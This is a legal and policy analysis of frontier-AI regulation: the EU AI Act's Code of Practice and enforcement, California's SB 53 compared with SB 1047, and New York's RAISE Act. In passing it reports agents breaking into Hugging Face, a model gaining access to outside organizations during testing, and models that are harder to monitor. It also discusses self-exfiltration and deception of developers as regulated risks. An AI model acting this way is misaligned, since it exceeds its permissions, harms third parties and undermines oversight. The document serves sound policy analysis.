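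The risk tier and safety margin a provider chooses can determine whether it may release a model. Suppose a company sets its biological tier at the point where a model would give an untrained person a 10% chance of making a weapon, the figure Karnofsky suggested. Under its framework, a model in that tier is acceptable only with certain safeguards. Tests of a new model suggest a 7% chance. If the company adds a margin of 5 percentage points, it must treat the chance as 12% and cannot release the model until the safeguards are ready. With a margin of 2 points, the figure is 9% and it can release the model without them. A competitor that had set its tier at 20% could release the same model without the safeguards under either margin.

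The Code requires the tier and the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number for either. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, through best practice or something better. CSET observes that providers "get to determine the level of risk they deem acceptable" but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch. This constraint is limited, because a provider can revise its framework if it records what it changed and why.

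The Code requires a measurable risk limit but lets the company choose it, whereas SB 1047 set a vague legal limit, "unreasonable risk". The Code also applies earlier in a model's life than SB 1047, because Measure 4.2 covers development as well as use and release. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers development.

OpenAI has signed the Code, which requires a company's risk scale to include a tier its model has not reached. Astra has reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's 2025 framework, in cybersecurity, so OpenAI would have to define a higher tier in whichever document it uses to comply with the Code. This requirement prevents a company from running out of defined risk levels just when its models become most dangerous. The Code would still have left the first decision on release to OpenAI. The company judged its own safeguards sufficient, and under Measure 4.2 its judgment is the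 one that counts, at least until the Commission challenges it.

Of the five duties, Measure 4.2 looks like a release prohibition, except that the developer sets the risk level. For a signatory, it works more like an adherence duty with minimum required content. The Code requires the framework to include a stopping point, so a company cannot avoid the duty by leaving it out.

### Security, the Model Report and incidents

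A provider must also protect its model from theft. The protections must at least withstand a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no inside access. They must also guard against insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the provider's systems. The duty ends once the provider publishes the model's weights. Models less capable than one already available for download are exempt.

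Safeguards against misuse must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, given how the provider releases the model. For a company that publishes weights, meeting this requirement is as difficult as it would have been under SB 1047, and a recall would not reach downloaded copies. The Code does not prohibit open release, but its examples of safeguards include not publishing the weights at first.

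Before it puts a model on the market, the provider writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
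- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- a description of how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The list of conditions is perhaps the most useful item for a regulator. A company might write that its finding depends on a filter catching nearly all requests for help with pathogens. If someone later shows how to get past the filter, the company's stated condition no longer holds, so its justification fails and it has to update the report. Even if this never happens, the company must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

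The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, though a provider acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies the justification straight away. As under SB 1047, no official has to approve the model in advance. But the European regulator has the company's reasoning from the start, whereas California's Attorney General would have had to ask for the unredacted protocol and test records.

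The public sees much less than the AI Office. Providers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and not at all for models similar to ones already known to be safe. CSET criticized this because it limits outside scrutiny. Oversight relies heavily on the AI Office having enough skilled people to read what it receives.

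The deadline for a provider's first report on an incident depends on the harm. The reporting period begins when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Event to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
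| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the reporting deadline. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 1047 set a single deadline of 72 hours, which is stricter than the Code's for every kind of event except damage to infrastructure.

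### Three drafts and a divided industry

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. Over nine months they consulted companies, civil society groups and researchers, and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. In their closing statement they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints without saying which proposals they had dropped as a result.

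The list of compulsory risks changed the most visibly between drafts. The first draft had six, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft there were four, and discrimination had moved to an optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that this made protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. As a compromise, the final text keeps the four named risks but requires providers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Providers must also take automated AI research into account, but as a source of risk rather than a risk of its own.

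Google and Meta, by contrast, complained in early 2025 that the drafts went beyond the Act. Google still signed the final version, but Meta refused.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. By late 2025, IBM and Mistral AI had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, and signing the Code obliges them to write one only if they offer a model with systemic risk. Many of the smaller signatories probably do not offer such a model, so the safety chapter requires nothing of them.

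Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the longest and most demanding of the three and the only one with a duty to hold a model back. In July 2025 the company said on X that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. The Commission notes that xAI must therefore prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

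Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, gave the company's reasons in a LinkedIn post the same month, writing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the safety chapter includes risk tiers, safety margins and a decision not to proceed, none of which Article 55 mentions. The Code's defenders can answer that a company has no obvious way to "mitigate" an unacceptable risk if it is free to release the model anyway.

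### Is a voluntary code binding?

Meta faced no immediate penalty for refusing to sign the Code, but Article 55 of the AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. As CSET puts it, following the Code is voluntary but complying with the Act is not. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its models.

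The Code is also likely to influence what the AI Office expects from companies that did not sign. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, a company that rejects risk tiers will have to offer an alternative that serves the same purpose.

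But this reply does not fully answer the criticism, because the binding Act is general and the precise tripwire appears only in the voluntary Code. A non-signatory could argue that it mitigates risks continuously and does not need a fixed stopping point. The Commission would then have to show that this falls short of Article 55, possibly in court, and no court has yet interpreted the article's requirements for such a case. A signatory's position is also less clear than it seems, because the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but a breach of the Code is not an offense in itself. A signatory that released a model in breach of its own risk tiers would lose its easiest proof of compliance and would struggle to explain why the risk was acceptable after all. This puts strong pressure on signatories, but it is not equivalent to a statutory ban on the release.

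A different weakness is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The Future Society and other groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed this out in an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check such claims independently, including how much compute a company used and how its models performed in tests. The EU relies on the provider at every stage. The provider estimates its own compute, which determines whether Article 55 applies, then sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable.

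### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not punish them for breaches. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists by article. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to require access to a model and test it, or have others test it. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows it to fine providers.

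WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving $1 billion worth of computing power could have cost at most $100 million, and usually only after someone had suffered harm. The EU can fine a company before any harm occurs, and can also fine it for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

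The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is the closest thing in the EU system to a release ban controlled by a public authority. The Commission can use it even if the provider does not admit that the model has crossed one of the provider's own risk tiers. It would normally begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These commitments would have more legal force than anything in a company's framework because the Commission could enforce them directly.

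So far, the Commission has preferred dialogue to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, to continue after August much as before, with the formal powers held in reserve. This preference is partly due to limited staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. A year earlier, the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for experts. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

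The Office has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with several. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators, and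 monitoring after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with particular incidents.

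One of these incidents also tested the reporting rules. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a report about it. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. If the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it under the Code. It is far from clear whether posting messages on someone else's wiki is such a breach, and the Commission has not said.

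In October, the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk's November newsletter, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

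As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, it told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that officials were preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall under these powers.

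A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the exemption as the central question of the case, and lawyers cited by Constantin thought it put testing outside the Act's scope. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

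The answer will also affect the Code's tripwire. Measure 4.2 applies to development, so a signatory promises to stop before it has anything to sell. If the lawyers are right, that part of the promise may not be legally enforceable, and the Commission could act only once the model was on the market. The Act does apply before release in one respect, since a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk, but this is much weaker than a duty to stop. The gap would matter most when a company uses a model internally for months before releasing it, a case SB 1047 addressed by extending its ban to internal use.

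The EU's recent simplification of its digital laws has so far not weakened these powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on schedule. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, until 2 December 2027, and the rules for those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The EU has therefore delayed much of the use-based regulation that Newsom preferred, while its rules for the developers of the largest models are already in force.

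## California's SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that California should regulate advanced AI only on the basis of evidence, and he recruited three experts to help provide it. They were Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (then president of the Carnegie Endowment) and Jennifer Tour Chayes (a dean at the University of California, Berkeley). Their group published its final report on 17 June 2025, a few weeks before the EU's Code of Practice. On 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

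### The expert report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill but offered eight principles for writing one. Its main idea was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but outsiders need ways to check their claims. The report called transparency "often insufficient" without such checks and recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

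The experts based part of their argument on the example of the oil industry. ExxonMobil's own researchers had modeled global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. The experts concluded that companies with a commercial interest in a technology should not be the only ones to assess its risks, though they did not accuse AI companies of conduct like ExxonMobil's. They also cited a 2024 index in which the major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

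Bommasani and colleagues counted forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, a broader view than Newsom had suggested in his veto message. They reasoned that we can know a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They also cited findings from after the veto, such as OpenAI's o3 model outperforming 94% of expert virologists. If forecasts count as evidence, a legislature can justify a tripwire for an ability that no model has yet.

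The experts wanted incentives for developers to "create and follow through on stated safety practices". SB 53 made doing so a legal duty.

### Wiener's amendments

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. He announced much larger amendments on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and presented them as applying the experts' recommendations. The largest companies would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. As with SB 1047, Wiener said the bill would codify promises the companies had already made.

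Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger than the final law, which omits two of their requirements. According to a California Legislature analysis of one earlier version, developers would have had to publicly disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and document what they did in response. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) also show a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and would have sent a summary to the Attorney General.

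### Who and what the law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes by the developer. The model in the earlier worked example, whose main training run took 9.6 × 10^25 operations, would therefore become a frontier model once its developer used more than 4 × 10^24 further operations on reinforcement learning. SB 53 has no condition about training cost.

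Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". "Large frontier developers" are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, including having a framework, apply only to them. In autumn 2025 the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five Bay Area companies that the law would regulate: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

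A smaller frontier developer has to publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that ignored its reporting duties would face no fine under it.

"Catastrophic risk" means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

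- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the other source is also an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same information. The definition also excludes falls in share prices and lawful activity by the federal government.

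The second item excludes attacks that a model carries out under meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that shut down a power grid and caused $2 billion of damage, the gang's direction would probably count as meaningful human oversight. The risk of such an attack would then not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and the developer's framework would not have to address it. SB 1047, by contrast, covered attacks on critical infrastructure in which a model gave precise instructions.

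### The framework and the reports

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices
2. setting the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them
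3. applying safeguards in light of the test results
4. reviewing those results and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. having third parties assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against outsiders and insiders
8. recognizing critical safety incidents and responding to them
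9. organizing the company so that it carries out the framework
10. managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains little more than the release date, the languages and formats the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps they took under the framework. They can include all this in the system card that most of them already publish with a new model.

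These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends confidential summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are the only regular disclosure the act requires about unreleased models, and this requirement does not oblige the developer to stop using a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

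Developers can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, if they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the Attorney General a right to see the unredacted text.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

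If a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with the EU's limit of 3% of turnover. The act does not explain how to count violations, which could greatly affect the total penalty if a company broke the same promise every day for months.

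### Critical safety incidents

The act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- "loss of control of a frontier model", if it kills or injures someone
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

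Three of these require someone to have suffered harm. For catastrophic risk, the harm presumably has to meet the definition's threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to OES until somebody was hurt. Under the EU's Code, the deadline for reporting such a theft is five days.

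Only deception by a model can be reportable before it causes any harm, and it must meet three conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or another company. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. It must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which leaves the developer considerable room for judgment. A model that breaks into another company's computers during a test of its hacking skills, without hiding anything from its developer or injuring anyone, fits none of the four descriptions. This gap became important in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

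A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From 2027, OES will publish an anonymized summary each year, so the public may not learn which company had an incident.

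### Whistleblowers

The new protections cover employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

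Other employees still have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a violation of the law. Bommasani and colleagues had noted that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. It is now illegal for a large frontier developer to break a promise in its published framework, so the general law protects any of its employees who report it. Neither law covers contractors, although AI companies often rely on them to attack models in search of weaknesses.

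### A duty without a safety level

SB 53 imposes an adherence duty because it enforces whatever the developer has promised. It does not define an acceptable level of risk or require a particular safeguard for any capability. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

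Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives an untrained person more than a 10% chance of making a biological weapon, unless certain filters are in place. Another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations" for such a model. Both then find that their models give an untrained person a 15% chance, and release them without filters. The first company has violated SB 53, while the second has probably complied, provided it considered mitigations. Yet the two models are equally dangerous.

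The law therefore makes it easier to penalize a developer for breaking a precise promise than a vague one. The EU's Code limits this problem by requiring developers to define measurable risk tiers and not to proceed when risks are unacceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds and reviews its safeguards before release, but the developer can still decide to proceed with a model that exceeds a threshold.

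SB 53 might not deter even the first company much. It provides for a civil penalty but does not mention a court order to stop a release, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction. A company that expected a new model to earn hundreds of millions of dollars could break its promise and pay the penalty. But it would also have to tell the public it had done so, or risk a second violation for misleading them, and the embarrassment might hurt it more than the fine.

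The Attorney General would first have to learn of the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This is a serious weakness because Wiener based the law on "trust but verify", and the deleted audits were the main means of verification.

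### What remained of SB 1047

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53, both before its final amendments and as Newsom signed it.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
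| Size condition | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| Casualties that count as catastrophic | "Mass casualties" | 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only after injury or death |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
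| Contractors protected as whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can change the law's scope | A state agency, with a board's approval | The Attorney General | Only the legislature |

SB 53 also omits the Board of Frontier Models, identity checks on customers of large computing clusters, and the duty to have a protocol and security measures in place before training. It imposes no duty of reasonable care either; the legislature only observes in the introductory findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

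SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few respects. It usually lets the state collect penalties without waiting for harm. It also requires regular summaries about internal use and risk summaries at each release, which SB 1047 did not require in that form. One of the final amendments strengthened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100, as the table shows. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had questioned the higher figure at a committee hearing. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press.

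### Passage and company positions

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September 2025, and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 8 the next day. The Assembly margin was wider than SB 1047's 48 to 16 the year before, but the Senate margin was almost the same.

Anthropic was the only leading developer to support the bill publicly. In a letter that the Assembly committee's staff reproduced, Anthropic welcomed disclosure requirements in place of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without a law, companies might face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs to keep up with rivals. The bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and others already followed, so a company that already had a framework would have to change fairly little.

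OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that complied with federal or international rules as complying with California's. Google took no public position. Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could build an equally risky model. The governor's own experts had also advised against thresholds based on developer size.

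Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size. The objection was evidently not strong enough to stop a bill he otherwise liked. The two bills differed in what they required of the companies they covered, which suggests that SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and liability mattered more to the veto than he admitted in his veto message.

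*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls the expert report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively" and presents the law as a blueprint for other states. Much of the message concerns federal regulation. If the federal government adopts standards at least as protective as SB 53's, Newsom wants California to align its law with them so that companies do not face duplicate rules. For incident reports, SB 53 already lets OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

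The three leaders of the expert group, including Li, who had opposed SB 1047, gave the act a modest endorsement in a joint statement. They wrote that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### Did lobbying weaken the bill?

The San Francisco Public Press argued that lobbying by AI companies had removed the bill's strongest provisions, but its reporters could not find out who had asked for which change. Wiener said he could not recall many details, and his office declined to answer. But his spokesman confirmed that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions, that Wiener had talked to TechNet, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance.

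The best evidence comes from the Assembly committee's staff, who wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The changes they list include dropping the audits, lowering the penalty, limiting which incidents must be reported and excluding contractors. So the critics are right that industry opposition shaped the final text. It is less clear whether the stronger version would have become law, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill with audits and heavier penalties.

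Some supporters of the early drafts were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the San Francisco Public Press that if SB 53 were California's only AI safety law, it would be "nowhere near good enough". The statute protects covered employees who report any violation of the act, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it reported that whistleblowers are protected only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. But the new rules don't protect a covered employee who reports a danger that is neither a violation nor large enough to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property.

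Two of the bill's sponsors defended the compromise. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, said that protecting too many people would let some of them use the law unfairly against companies, and that he took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called transparency "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, so the state should first require the information it needs to regulate well. Wiener told a hearing that the bill was "very light touch" and that a disaster in an unregulated industry would provoke a much harsher reaction.

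Woodside's argument is consistent with the expert report, but it makes the deletions harder to defend, because audits and reports of stolen weights would have produced the kind of evidence he wanted. The law still produces some of that evidence, mainly frameworks and risk summaries that the companies write themselves.

### What California has yet to decide

More than a year after the signing, much of the law's effect still depends on how the state applies it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen researchers led by Scott Singer, examines the choices that remain. Singer was one of the two lead writers of the 2025 expert report. The group also included Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who now works at OES.

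California has not settled which companies the law should cover in the long run. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. It can suggest criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's capabilities, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The state must also decide how detailed a framework has to be, since the statute lists the ten topics without saying how much a company must write about each. This choice may matter more than any other, because there will be few specific commitments to enforce if the Attorney General accepts general descriptions. If the Attorney General instead treats a vague framework as a failure to publish a "compliant document", the adherence duty could become considerably stronger without any change to the statute.

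OES also needs a way to sort the incident reports it receives and decide which are urgent. It has experience with fires and earthquakes, but a report that a model has deceived its developer is hard to assess without technical staff.

Ziosi and the other researchers regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Much of this research would happen inside the companies, where SB 53 requires only confidential summaries.

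Moses observed on 17 November that no California law yet sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The next day, Newsom's office announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

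## New York's RAISE Act: a release ban passed, then removed

On 12 June 2025, the New York legislature passed a ban on unsafe releases much like the one Newsom had vetoed. The ban was part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the act that December, but only after legislators agreed to replace nearly all of it with a text modeled on California's SB 53. The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, has no release ban and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

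### The bill that passed in June 2025

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A frontier model was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, the same two conditions as SB 1047.

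The bill also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if it was distilled from a frontier model and the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The rule covered models that a compute threshold alone could miss, since a distilled model can have the larger model's dangerous abilities but take far less computation to train. But a company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model, and nothing else on frontier models, would have had no duties, because its total spending was far below $100 million.

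"Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The developer's use, storage or release of a model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through the model acting with no meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct also had to be something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

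Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a better design or better safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. This partly addressed the complaint that SB 1047 might make a careful developer liable for whatever others did with its model.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put in place "appropriate safeguards" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

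Section 1421(2), the release ban, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As in SB 1047, the ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for development, evaluation and compliance with the law. The bill therefore contained four of the five duties, all except the shutdown capability.

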